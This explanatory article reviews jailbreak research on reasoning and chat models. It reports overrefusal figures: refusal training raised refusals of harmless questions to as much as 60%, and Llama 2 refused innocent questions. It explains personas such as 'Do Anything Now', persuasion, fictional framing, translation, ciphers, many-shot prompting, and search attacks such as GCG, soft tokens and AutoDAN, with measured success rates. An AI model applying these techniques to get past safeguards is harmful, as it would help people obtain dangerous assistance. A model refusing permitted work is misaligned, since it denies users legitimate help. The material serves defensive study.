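# Are reasoning models easier or harder to jailbreak? Attack methods, measured gaps and what they show

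## What reasoning models, jailbreaks and adversarial perturbations are

A jailbreak is an input altered so that a language model gives help its developer trained it to refuse. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are trained to refuse requests such as how to build a weapon, but people keep finding wordings that get around this training.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate reasoning before its final answer. This reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the developer may show it to the user or hide it. Researchers disagree on whether reasoning models are easier or harder to jailbreak than models that answer at once. Some think they are harder to jailbreak because a model that works through a request is more likely to notice what the request is for and recall the rules that apply. Others think they are easier to jailbreak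 because an attacker can also read or steer the trace, and the trace can contain harmful material even when the final answer does not. A third group attributes the difference mostly to how the developer trained the model to refuse and what filters surround it, rather than to the reasoning itself.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

A chat model starts as a base model, which has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token. Developers add the habit of refusing afterwards, usually beginning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The examples mix ordinary questions and answers with harmful prompts paired with refusals, and training minimises

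$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here x is the prompt, y the example answer, y_t its t-th token, and π_θ the probability that a model with weights θ gives to that token. The formula has no term for harm. Training just makes the words of a refusal more probable after prompts like those in the examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up only about 5% of the data, yet the model then responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

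Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often follows. The model produces answers, a second model trained on people's preferences scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this method was central to how early chat models learned to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Several models released in 2023, most famously Meta's Llama 2 chat models, refused innocent questions because they contained a word like "kill", and people blamed "too much RLHF". The textbook calls it inaccurate to blame the training method for such failures, which also reflect deployment settings such as the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text).

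The way a model is trained to refuse strongly affects how well it resists jailbreaks. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training three small base models to refuse: plain fine-tuning, fine-tuning on examples that reason about a request's safety before deciding, and preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Before this training, harmful prompts from the StrongREJECT test set, some plain and some disguised, succeeded against Meta's Llama-3.1-8B 65.5% of the time. They succeeded 34.3% of the time after plain fine-tuning, 6.7% after fine-tuning with reasoning and 1.2% after preference optimisation. On a second set of 2,000 adversarial prompts, the rates were 47.8%, 45.3% and 21.8% respectively, so the reasoning examples hardly helped there. Preference optimisation used a different set of 11,179 prompts, while the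 other two methods used 20,000, so some of its lead may come from the data. All three methods also raised the share of harmless questions the model refused, from 6.0% to between 34.4% and 59.6%.

### Reasoning models and thinking mode

A reasoning model generates text in two stages, which Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, call the reasoning stage and the response stage. Given an input x, the model first writes a trace z, each token of which depends on x and on the trace so far. It then writes an answer y that depends on both:

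$$z \sim p(z \mid x), \qquad y \sim p(y \mid x, z)$$

Everything in the reasoning trace becomes part of the context for the answer. A safety rule in the trace therefore makes a refusal more likely, while a plan for complying makes compliance more likely.

Developers can train the trace as well as the answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) outlines deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used for its reasoning models o1 and o3. OpenAI adds its written safety policy to a prompt, tells a reasoning model to consult the policy, and records the resulting trace and answer. A separate judge model removes examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the model on the remaining traces and answers, with the policy removed from the prompts, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. After this training, OpenAI applies reinforcement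 learning.

A reasoning model can fail to recall the policy when it reasons about a request. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 for the same technical information in two wordings. o3 refused the blunter one and cited the policy in its trace. It answered the neutral one in full, and the published excerpt of that trace treats the request as a calculation and doesn't mention policy. One pair of prompts can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a reasoning model can work on the calculation when it should be considering the policy.

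For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward for each response to a safety-related prompt to r = h × s, where h scores helpfulness and s scores the safety of the output, both between 0 and 1. A plainly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a refusal gets more if it offers a safe alternative. Yuan and colleagues tested the change by comparing two reasoning models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained with the new method was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on openly malicious ones. Since both models reasoned, the improvement must have come from the safety training.

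Some models can answer with or without a reasoning trace from the same weights, and the setting that switches between the two is called the thinking mode. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, a control word at the end of the query sets it. Switching modes keeps the weights fixed, but the model can still reason in its answer when thinking is off. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B's responses to problems from a mathematics competition averaged 16,466 tokens with thinking on and 12,506 with it off, compared with 1,729 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. Turning thinking off cut markers of second thoughts such as "wait" from 98 per response to 0.17, but the responses stayed long because the model did its working in the answer. Competition problems invite long working, so the effect may be far smaller on a request that takes one line to refuse. Still,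 a comparison of the two modes tests more reasoning against less, which is weaker than testing reasoning against none.

Researchers can also vary the length of the trace, and with it the inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. Wu and colleagues did this with budget forcing. When the trace reaches a set limit, the software inserts the marker that ends reasoning and a cue for the final answer. If the model starts to end its reasoning early, the software inserts "Wait" so that it continues. Commercial services offer looser controls. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes a mode that lets users set a token budget for each request, and Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* describes its newer replacement, a scale of effort levels. At the lowest level Claude skips thinking on simple tasks, and at the highest it always thinks, with no limit on depth. According to Amazon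 Web Services' own *Adaptive thinking* guide, users can neither switch thinking off nor fix a budget in Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5 and 5.1, though they can still switch it off in Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Outsiders therefore cannot compare those Fable and Mythos models with thinking on and off. They can compare effort levels, but at the lower ones the model may skip thinking.

### What counts as a perturbation

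The term adversarial perturbation comes from work on image classifiers. Take a photograph x of a cat that a classifier labels correctly. The attacker looks for a second image x′ that gets a different label, under the condition

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le \varepsilon$$

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. With one common choice of norm and a limit of 8/255, no pixel value may move by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, and a person still sees the same cat. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that the field needed such a bound because swapping the cat for a dog would also change the label but would prove nothing. The norm is a rough proxy for "still looks the same".

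Jailbreaks have no bound on the input comparable to the one for image perturbations, so the check has to be on the output. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak attack as a transformation that maps a base request P, the harmful request in plain form, to a new prompt P′. The transformation can add a sentence, re-encode the whole text or, in the limiting case, leave P unchanged. The model responds to P′, and a judge (a person, a rule or another model) decides whether the response succeeds with respect to P. Scoring against P keeps the attacker's goal fixed.

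A harmless example shows why that is harder. Suppose a developer trains a model never to reveal the ending of a certain detective film, and the base request is "Tell me how the film ends." Changing one word gives "Tell me when the film ends", which asks about the running time instead. Translating the original into Welsh changes almost every letter but keeps the goal. The number of changed characters therefore doesn't show whether two requests have the same goal. An attacker might also ask, "Write a scene in which two strangers argue about how the film ends." The model might name the real culprit, name the wrong one, or write a quarrel that never settles on an ending. None of these is a refusal, but only the first gives the attacker what the base request asked for, and a judge has to know the film's ending to recognise it.

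Rando and colleagues attribute the lack of a bound on jailbreak inputs to the rule being attacked. A classifier's correct label depends on the image, but a language model should never produce certain harmful outputs, whatever the input, so an attacker may use any input. Taken literally, this allows silly attacks, such as asking a model to repeat harmful text that the user has just supplied. Some researchers think a rule that never varies with context helps the defender. Rando and colleagues reply that a model can reveal the same knowledge in many forms, such as answers to a series of harmless-looking questions.

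### Prompt injection, prompt extraction and wrong answers

Three other kinds of attack often share a page with jailbreaks. They differ in who attacks and in what the attacker wants.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes it as a direct prompting attack meant to get round restrictions on a model's output. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in material the model will read, and the user is often the victim. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a recipe page, and a hidden line on the page tells the assistant to recommend a brand of flour. The assistant would have no reason to refuse a request about flour, but it fails if it obeys the third party. People don't always keep the two terms separate. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, complained that people keep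 saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, and NIST itself writes of injecting a jailbreak. Some papers state which attacks they cover. *DoubtProbe* (2026), on a defence against jailbreaks, considers only prompts that come directly from the user and excludes injection through documents, tools or agents.

Prompt extraction tries to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. For example, an attacker might try to make a museum's chatbot repeat instructions that include a discount code. Other perturbations only cause mistakes and don't involve getting past a refusal. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) starts with a multiple-choice question that a target model answers correctly and looks for a rewording that the target gets wrong but other models still get right.

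Papers on "robustness" often combine several of these, which can hide different results. Wu and colleagues gave open-weight reasoning models (models anyone can download and run) between 100 and 16,000 tokens to think. With the larger budget, the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%, and its resistance to prompt extraction rose from around 60% to 80%. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every budget. Wu and colleagues point out that their injection and extraction prompts stated the rule to follow, so a model that reasoned for longer had something definite to check against. A harmful request doesn't include such a rule, and the model has to work out for itself whether to refuse. The harmful requests were also undisguised, so the constant refusal rate doesn't show how longer reasoning affects responses to disguised ones.

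### Threat models

A threat model states an attacker's goal, access, knowledge and budget. Without one, a claim that a model resists jailbreaks means little. Chouldechova and colleagues define a threat model as a triple: the criteria for success, a distribution over the base requests of interest, and the conditions under which the attacker works. They distinguish the true success criteria from the judge, which only approximates them. Attack success rate is the share of base requests on which an attack succeeds. The difference in this rate between two models, called a robustness gap, is informative only if both models faced the same threat model.

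The attacker's access to the model matters most in practice. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients and can calculate which changes to the input will help. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, as any customer can. NIST also describes an intermediate category, in which the attacker knows, for example, the architecture but not the weights. Definitions of white-box access differ slightly. NIST's includes knowledge of the training data, while *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, includes full access to the model's internals but not to the data. White-box and black-box attacks can both be adaptive, meaning that the attacker chooses each new attempt based on earlier responses or on knowledge of the defences.

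*Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) describes a typical black-box attack. The attacker has a harmful request and a general knowledge of jailbreak techniques, but knows nothing about the target's architecture, weights or training. A second language model drafts the prompts, an automatic evaluator scores the target's responses, and the attacker revises and retries, up to a limit of B queries. A higher limit makes the attacker more likely to succeed.

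The threat model in *SoK* excludes attackers who fine-tune the model or prefill its response, which means writing the opening words and letting the model continue. This is reasonable for studying the model's own behaviour, but anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can do both. A good score under this threat model is therefore weak evidence of how safe an open-weight model is once an attacker has its weights.

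Threat models for reasoning models need to specify the attacker's access to the trace, which older threat models did not. Wu and colleagues found that earlier work on reasoning and robustness had assumed, without saying so, that the trace was hidden. At the time of their 2025 paper, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commonly hid the trace, while open-weight models and xAI's commercial Grok service showed it. Someone running an open-weight model can also write the beginning of the trace and have the model continue reasoning from there.

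## Common jailbreak techniques and why they work

In many jailbreaks, the attacker applies a technique to the base request and sends the result, without using the model's replies to search for a better prompt. The attacker may set the request in a story, argue for it, translate it, encode it, place it after many examples of an assistant complying, or ask the model to play a character. All of these techniques work with black-box access, and an attacker can copy or automate most of them.

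In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why such techniques work, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, which later researchers still use. Wei et al. tried about 30 attacks and controls on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their main test used 32 harmful prompts taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, and they labelled every answer by hand.

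### Competing objectives

Developers train a chat model to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These objectives compete when an attacker writes a prompt that the model can refuse only by predicting text badly or following instructions badly.

Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective itself. Their example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. In simplified form, its reinforcement learning maximised

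$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0\big) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

Here r is the reward for an answer and π_θ is the model in training. The β term penalises the model for drifting from π_0, its state before this stage. The γ term rewards it for predicting ordinary text from the pretraining data D. Neither term directly rewards safety, and neither disappears when the model gets larger, so Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone won't remove the conflict. The formula doesn't show how large the conflict is, because that depends on the values of β and γ and on how strongly the reward favours refusing.

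Wei and colleagues tested the idea with two simple attacks. The first is an instruction to open the answer with an enthusiastic phrase. The model tends to follow this instruction because it is harmless, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely comes after enthusiasm. The attack worked on 22% of the prompts with GPT-4, but on only 6% when they replaced the phrase with a plain greeting. The second is an instruction not to use the usual wording of a refusal. It worked on 25% of the prompts, and on none when they reversed the rules. Extra instructions alone therefore don't explain the effect, although each rate is based on only 32 prompts.

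### Mismatched generalisation

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to read one kind of text without learning to refuse harmful requests written that way.

The main example in *Jailbroken* is Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the prompts when the request was in Base64 and asked for an answer in Base64. The rate fell to 9% with only the request encoded and 6% with only the answer encoded. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, was safer here only because it mostly couldn't understand requests in Base64. It gave neither a refusal nor an answer 91% of the time.

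Wei and colleagues conclude that a model needs "safety-capability parity", meaning that its safeguards must be about as capable as the model itself. For example, a filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a harmful request written in it. The researchers could study the commercial models only from outside, so their evidence for both causes is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two causes as a hypothesis, and proposes refining it by identifying which domains of language each stage of training covers.

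### Personas, fiction and persuasion

In a persona attack, the attacker keeps the request unchanged but adds instructions to play a character who has no rules, most famously "Do Anything Now", or DAN. Personas use competing objectives, since the model can't refuse the request without disobeying the instruction to stay in character. The attacker can copy a prompt from a website without knowing anything about the model. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023, many of them personas. They tested 55 of the prompts on GPT-3.5. The average prompt succeeded 68.5% of the time and the best one 99.8%. These rates overstate what the prompts added, because the test questions included requests for legal and financial advice, which models often answered without any jailbreak.

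Fictional framing changes the request itself by asking for a story, and the attacker needs to supply only a plot. The previous section's scene of two strangers arguing about a film's ending is a harmless example. Training a model to follow instructions encourages it to write a detailed, convincing scene, which conflicts with leaving out the forbidden details. Safety training may also not cover unusual literary forms.

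Persuasion attacks use everyday language to give the model reasons to comply, so they require no technical skill. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, drew 40 techniques from social science and fine-tuned a language model to rewrite harmful requests with them. Logical appeals and endorsements by an authority were among the most effective on GPT-3.5, while threats did poorly. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) attributes the effect of persuasion to training on human dialogue, from which models learn patterns of social influence. Of the two causes, persuasion mainly exploits competing objectives, because a good reason makes a harmful request look more like one that a helpful assistant should answer.

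In a further test, Zeng and colleagues tried all 40 persuasion techniques on each of 50 requests, for up to three rounds. At least one rewording succeeded for 88% of requests with GPT-4, 86% with GPT-3.5 and 68% with Llama 2, but for none with Claude 1 or Claude 2. Their better-known figure of over 92% comes from ten rounds, or up to 400 prompts per request, so it doesn't measure how often a single persuasive prompt works. After three rounds, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differed by only one request out of 50, which is weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that stronger models may be easier to persuade.

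### Translation and encoding

An attacker can use a translation service to put a harmful request into a language that the model can read but that its safety training neglected. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful requests with Google Translate. GPT-4 complied with under 1% of them in English, 43% in Scots Gaelic and 53% in Zulu. An attacker who could try four low-resource languages, meaning languages with little text available for training, succeeded on 79% of requests, compared with 11% for four widely used languages.

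Attacks in two of the low-resource languages, Hmong and Guarani, succeeded less often. About two thirds of GPT-4's responses to them were unclear, and often it just identified the language or translated the request. This fits mismatched generalisation. The attack works when the model understands a language better than it applies its safety training in that language, and fails when its understanding of the language is also poor.

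Encoding changes the letters of a request, using a standard code such as Base64, a simple cipher, or character-level changes such as writing digits for letters or spelling words backwards. The model has to be able to read the result, and in 2023 many could not. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (2023) tested several models besides GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Of those other models, only Claude 2 could converse in ASCII, which writes each character as a number, and none could converse in the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet.

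Common codes soon became much less effective. Base64 worked on 34% of prompts in Wei and colleagues' test of GPT-4, but on 0.19% in a later test by Yong and colleagues, who suspect that OpenAI had added protection against it. The two tests used different prompts, which may explain some of the drop.

In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested ciphers they had invented, which safety training was unlikely to cover. GPT-4o decoded every Base64 request but gave harmful answers to only 10%. It decoded 98% of requests in one of the new ciphers and gave harmful answers to 40%. Combining two ciphers raised the rate of harmful answers to 78%. The prompts also included a sentence nudging the model to comply. That sentence alone had no effect on GPT-4o but succeeded 66% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, so it may account for most of the new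 cipher's 88% success rate on that model.

### Many-shot prompting

In many-shot prompting, the attacker places a long series of invented exchanges, in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, before the real request. The technique relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. The attacker needs enough examples to fill a long prompt and a model that accepts one.

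*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that success follows a power law, and reproduces this result on Llama-3.1-8B. If p_n is the probability of the harmful response after n examples, then roughly

$$-\log p_n \approx C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where C and α are positive constants. With made-up values of C = 16 and α = 0.5, the probability would be about 0.03% after 4 examples, 2% after 16 and 14% after 64.

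*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) offers an explanation based on Bayes' rule. It treats the model as having a harmful mode H and a safe mode S, with the examples d_1 to d_n as evidence about which applies:

$$\frac{P(H \mid d_1,\dots,d_n)}{P(S \mid d_1,\dots,d_n)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(S)}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(d_i \mid H)}{P(d_i \mid S)}$$

This form of the rule treats the examples as independent, with each harmful example raising the odds of the harmful mode and each benign one lowering them. This fits the experiments, in which success rose with both the number and the share of harmful examples on all seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5.

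However, *PANDAS* (2025) found that adding more examples didn't help on some open-weight models with about 8 billion parameters. It suggests that developers may have trained some of these models to resist many-shot prompts of a particular length, and notes that small models retain long inputs less well.

### When a technique uses both causes

The table sorts the techniques by the cause that best explains them.

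| Technique | What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Adds a character without rules | A prompt copied from a website | Competing objectives |
| Persuasion | Adds reasons to comply | Everyday arguments | Competing objectives |
| Fiction | Makes the request part of a story | A plot or literary form | Both |
| Many-shot | Adds examples of compliance | A long prompt and many examples | Both |
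| Translation | The language | A language the model reads but safety training neglected | Mismatched generalisation |
| Encoding | The letters | A code the model reads but safety training neglected | Mismatched generalisation |

Many-shot prompting uses both causes because pretraining rewards continuing a pattern, while a very long series of harmful exchanges is unlike most safety training.

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite harmful requests as literary texts, such as theological debates and cyberpunk tales, then asked 31 frontier models to interpret them. The attack success rate rose from 3.84% for the original requests to about 55% for the rewritten ones. Rates for the rewritten requests ranged from about 17% for Anthropic's models to over 65% for some other developers' models, with OpenAI's at about 42%. The judges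 gave only a yes-or-no verdict, so these rates don't show how useful the answers were.

Galisai and colleagues designed the attack to use both causes. The strange style makes the request unlike familiar safety examples, and the analytical task competes with refusal. Because the attack makes both changes at once, the results can't show how much each contributed. To find out, researchers would have to test the strange style with a direct question and the analytical task with plain wording.

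Persona attacks involve both competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, though the first is more obvious. Claude v1.3 refused every harmful prompt in Wei and colleagues' role-play attacks, probably because Anthropic had trained it on harmful role-play. It also refused a harmless question in the same role-play, which suggests that the training had shifted the balance towards refusal without removing the conflict with helpfulness. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. But changing 10% of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. The update had covered particular wordings better than the technique itself, as mismatched generalisation predicts.

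The two causes are therefore better for explaining why a technique works than for sorting techniques into separate groups. Attackers can also exploit both causes at once on purpose. In *Jailbroken*, the strongest attack on GPT-4 combined Base64 with several attacks based on competing objectives. It succeeded on 94% of the 32 prompts with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude v1.3.

### Which techniques still work

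Translating a harmful request has lost most of its effect when used alone. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, sent 47 harmful requests in four African languages to seven commercial models from 2024 and early 2025. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time (17% in isiZulu and 13% in Kiswahili). Scripted multi-turn conversations worked far better, and they didn't depend on translation, since they succeeded between 53% and 84% of the time in English.

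*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared several of the older techniques on 50 requests and three small open-weight models. The rates below come from a judge model that scored whether each response was specific and convincing. A cruder judge, which only looked for refusal phrases, gave translation an average success rate of 96%.

| Technique | Llama 2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B |
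|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered request | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Translation, best of four languages | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| Twenty examples of compliance | 0% | 44% | 2% |
| Nested science-fiction stories | 30% | 32% | 50% |
| Persuasion, best of five techniques | 22% | 100% | 36% |

Fiction and persuasion were the most effective techniques on Qwen3-8B, the newest of the three models. Their success rates in the table aren't directly comparable, because persuasion had five attempts per request and fiction had one. Translation failed even with four attempts. Twenty examples may be too few to test many-shot prompting fairly, since it becomes more effective with more examples. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) also found that persuasion still works, with success rates across six models ranging from 28% on Llama 2 to 72% on Vicuna. Together with the literary rewrites,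 these results suggest that techniques that reframe a request have lasted better than those that only change its language.

### What the two causes predict for reasoning models

A reasoning model can work out a disguised request in its trace before it answers. It may then recognise the request as harmful and refuse, or it may carry it out. For an encoded request, the chance of a successful attack is roughly

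$$P(\text{success}) \approx P(\text{decode}) \times P(\text{comply} \mid \text{decode})$$

Reasoning should make a model more likely to decode an encoded request. It may also make the model less likely to comply, because once the trace contains the request in plain words, the request is in a form that safety training covers. Reasoning should therefore leave the model as safe or safer when the code is easy enough to read without it, but may make the model less safe when the code is hard. This account is only approximate, since Handa and colleagues found that models sometimes answered requests they had only partly decoded.

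*Three Minds, One Legend* (Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, applying one to six ciphers to each request. The results suggest thinking may help against a single cipher, but with two or more, the attack succeeded more often with thinking on. The success rate peaked at two ciphers with thinking off and at three with thinking on, where it passed 65%. After each peak, it fell as the model became less able to recover the request. The formula predicts this pattern. However, the evidence comes from one model, and the attack also used a fictional frame and supplied decoding steps, so encoding wasn't the only technique used.

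The training a reasoning model receives also matters. Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues tried five ordinary encodings on three models that can reason. Success rates were at most 1.6% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and between 0% and 16% on OpenAI's o4-mini, but between 44% and 56% on DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning alone can't explain a difference that large, although DeepSeek-R1 might have answered some of the requests even without the encoding. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) similarly found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to hand-written prompts than GPT-4 Turbo, which doesn't write a reasoning trace first.

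The competing-objectives explanation also predicts that reasoning can make a model either harder or easier to jailbreak. An instruction about how to begin the answer takes effect only after the reasoning trace, and by then the model may have decided to refuse. But a demanding task can fill the trace and leave out the safety rules, as when o3 treated a request for technical information as a calculation.

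In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) argue that this kind of overload helps explain their results on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. An educational framing succeeded in one of seven categories of harm. Adding a demand that the model rate its own answer raised this to five, and adding an expert persona as well left it at five. Shida and colleagues argue that the extra task took up reasoning the model needed to apply its safety rules, and that safety training had covered each technique separately but not the combination. They varied the prompt but not the amount of reasoning, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations. A longer reasoning trace should help the model refuse if overload is the problem, but may make no difference if the combination is simply unfamiliar.

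## How adversarial perturbations are generated by search

An attacker can use a program to search for the wording of a jailbreak. The program tries many altered prompts and measures how close each one comes to success. Search methods differ in how much of the target model the program can see, what it measures and how many prompts it tries. Most standard methods date from 2023 and 2024, before reasoning models were common. Several score a prompt by how the model's output begins, which poorly predicts the final answer when the model reasons first.

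### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The attacker leaves the base request unchanged and adds a suffix, a short run of tokens that usually looks like gibberish. A program improves the suffix one token at a time.

To do this, the program needs a number to reduce. Zou and colleagues chose an opening in which the model agrees to the request. For the earlier example of a model trained not to reveal a film's ending, it might be "Sure, here is how the film ends". The loss is the negative log-probability of that opening:

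$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(t_1,\dots,t_H \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p(t_i \mid x, t_{<i})$$

Here x is the whole prompt, including the suffix, and t_1 to t_H are the tokens of the opening. The attacker hopes that once the model has started to agree, it will continue. Instructing a model to begin with an enthusiastic phrase can work for the same reason. The opening repeats the request because a suffix could make "Sure" alone likely just by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke.

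At each step, the program calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token at every position in the suffix. The gradient gives a quick estimate of how much each token swap would change the loss. The program shortlists the k most promising swaps at each position and draws a random batch of B from them. It then runs the model on each candidate to get the exact loss, and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

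Suppose the suffix is "lamp lamp lamp" and the model gives the opening a probability of 0.01, for a loss of −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.61. The program draws three swaps, with these invented results:

| Swap | Estimated change in loss | Actual probability of the opening | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First "lamp" becomes "river" | −1.2 | 0.008 | 4.83 |
| Second "lamp" becomes "seven" | −0.9 | 0.030 | 3.51 |
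| Third "lamp" becomes "blue" | −0.4 | 0.015 | 4.20 |

The program keeps the second swap, and the next step starts from "lamp seven lamp". The first swap had the best estimate but made the loss worse. The gradient is only accurate for very small changes, and replacing a word is a large change, so the program has to compute the actual loss for each candidate.

Zou and colleagues ran GCG with 20 suffix tokens, a shortlist of 256 swaps per position, and 500 steps with batches of 512, for a total of 256,000 exact checks. An older method, AutoPrompt, picked one position in advance at each step and tested swaps only there. With the same batch size, testing swaps at every position raised the share of cases in which the open-weight model Vicuna-7B produced an exact harmful string from 25% with AutoPrompt to 88% with GCG.

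The program can also optimise one suffix for many requests by adding up their losses. On Llama 2, a suffix optimised on 25 requests worked on 84% of 100 new ones, while separate suffixes, each optimised for a single request, worked 56% of the time. The tests used different requests, but the result suggests that fitting one opening closely isn't the best way to get a harmful answer.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, examined this weakness directly. In one of their examples, GCG raised the probability of the chosen opening above 60% on Google's Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model then completed the answer harmlessly. They replaced the fixed opening with the expected score of the whole response:

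$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x')}\big[h(y)\big]$$

Here h(y) is a judge's score for how harmful response y is. The program samples responses and changes the suffix to shift probability from the less harmful ones to the more harmful ones. This objective roughly doubled GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B. On a version of Llama 3 protected by circuit breakers, a defence that retrains the model's internal representations, it raised the rate from 2% to 50%. The defended model was the same in both tests, so the 2% was due more to a poor attack objective than to the model's robustness.

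### Soft tokens

Before a model processes a token, it converts the token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. In a soft-token attack, the attacker optimises these numbers directly instead of choosing tokens from the vocabulary. If "lamp" had the embedding (0.2, 0.7) and "river" had (0.9, 0.1), GCG would have to pick one of them. A soft token could be (0.4, −0.3), which matches no word at all. Because the numbers can change by tiny amounts, the program can use ordinary gradient descent, with no shortlist or batch of swaps:

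$$s \leftarrow s - \eta \,\nabla_s \mathcal{L}(s)$$

Here s is the soft token and η is the size of the step.

To use soft tokens, an attacker must insert embeddings directly into the model, which customers of a commercial service can't do. In the OpenAI paper *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) used soft tokens on o1-preview and o1-mini. They call the attack unrealistic for an outsider but suggest that it may give an upper limit on an attacker's chances. The attack is realistic against open-weight models, since anyone running the weights can insert any embedding. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) studied this threat to open-weight models and found that earlier research had largely ignored it.

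In Zaremba and colleagues' tests, a few soft tokens with no limit on their length raised the success rate to nearly 100%, and the optimised embeddings grew to more than 1,000 times their normal length. The researchers therefore also tried a version that shrank the embeddings back to an ordinary length every few steps. They were less confident in those results because the limit makes the search harder, so it might have missed a stronger attack.

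### Genetic search

GCG's gibberish is easy to catch with a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a genetic algorithm to search for readable prompts. A language model first rewrites a hand-written jailbreak prompt into varied versions, which form the starting population. Each prompt's fitness score is the log-probability of an agreeing opening to the target model's reply, which is GCG's loss with the sign reversed.

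The fittest prompts pass to the next generation unchanged. The program picks parents for the rest at random, favouring fitter prompts:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Here S_i is the fitness of prompt i. With only two prompts, scoring −2 and −3, the program would pick the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. It then swaps sentences between parent prompts. For example, "I study film. Describe the last scene." and "I left early. Settle our bet." could produce "I study film. Settle our bet." A language model rephrases some of the results to add variety. AutoDAN also scores individual words by the average fitness of the prompts that contain them, and replaces words with higher-scoring near-synonyms.

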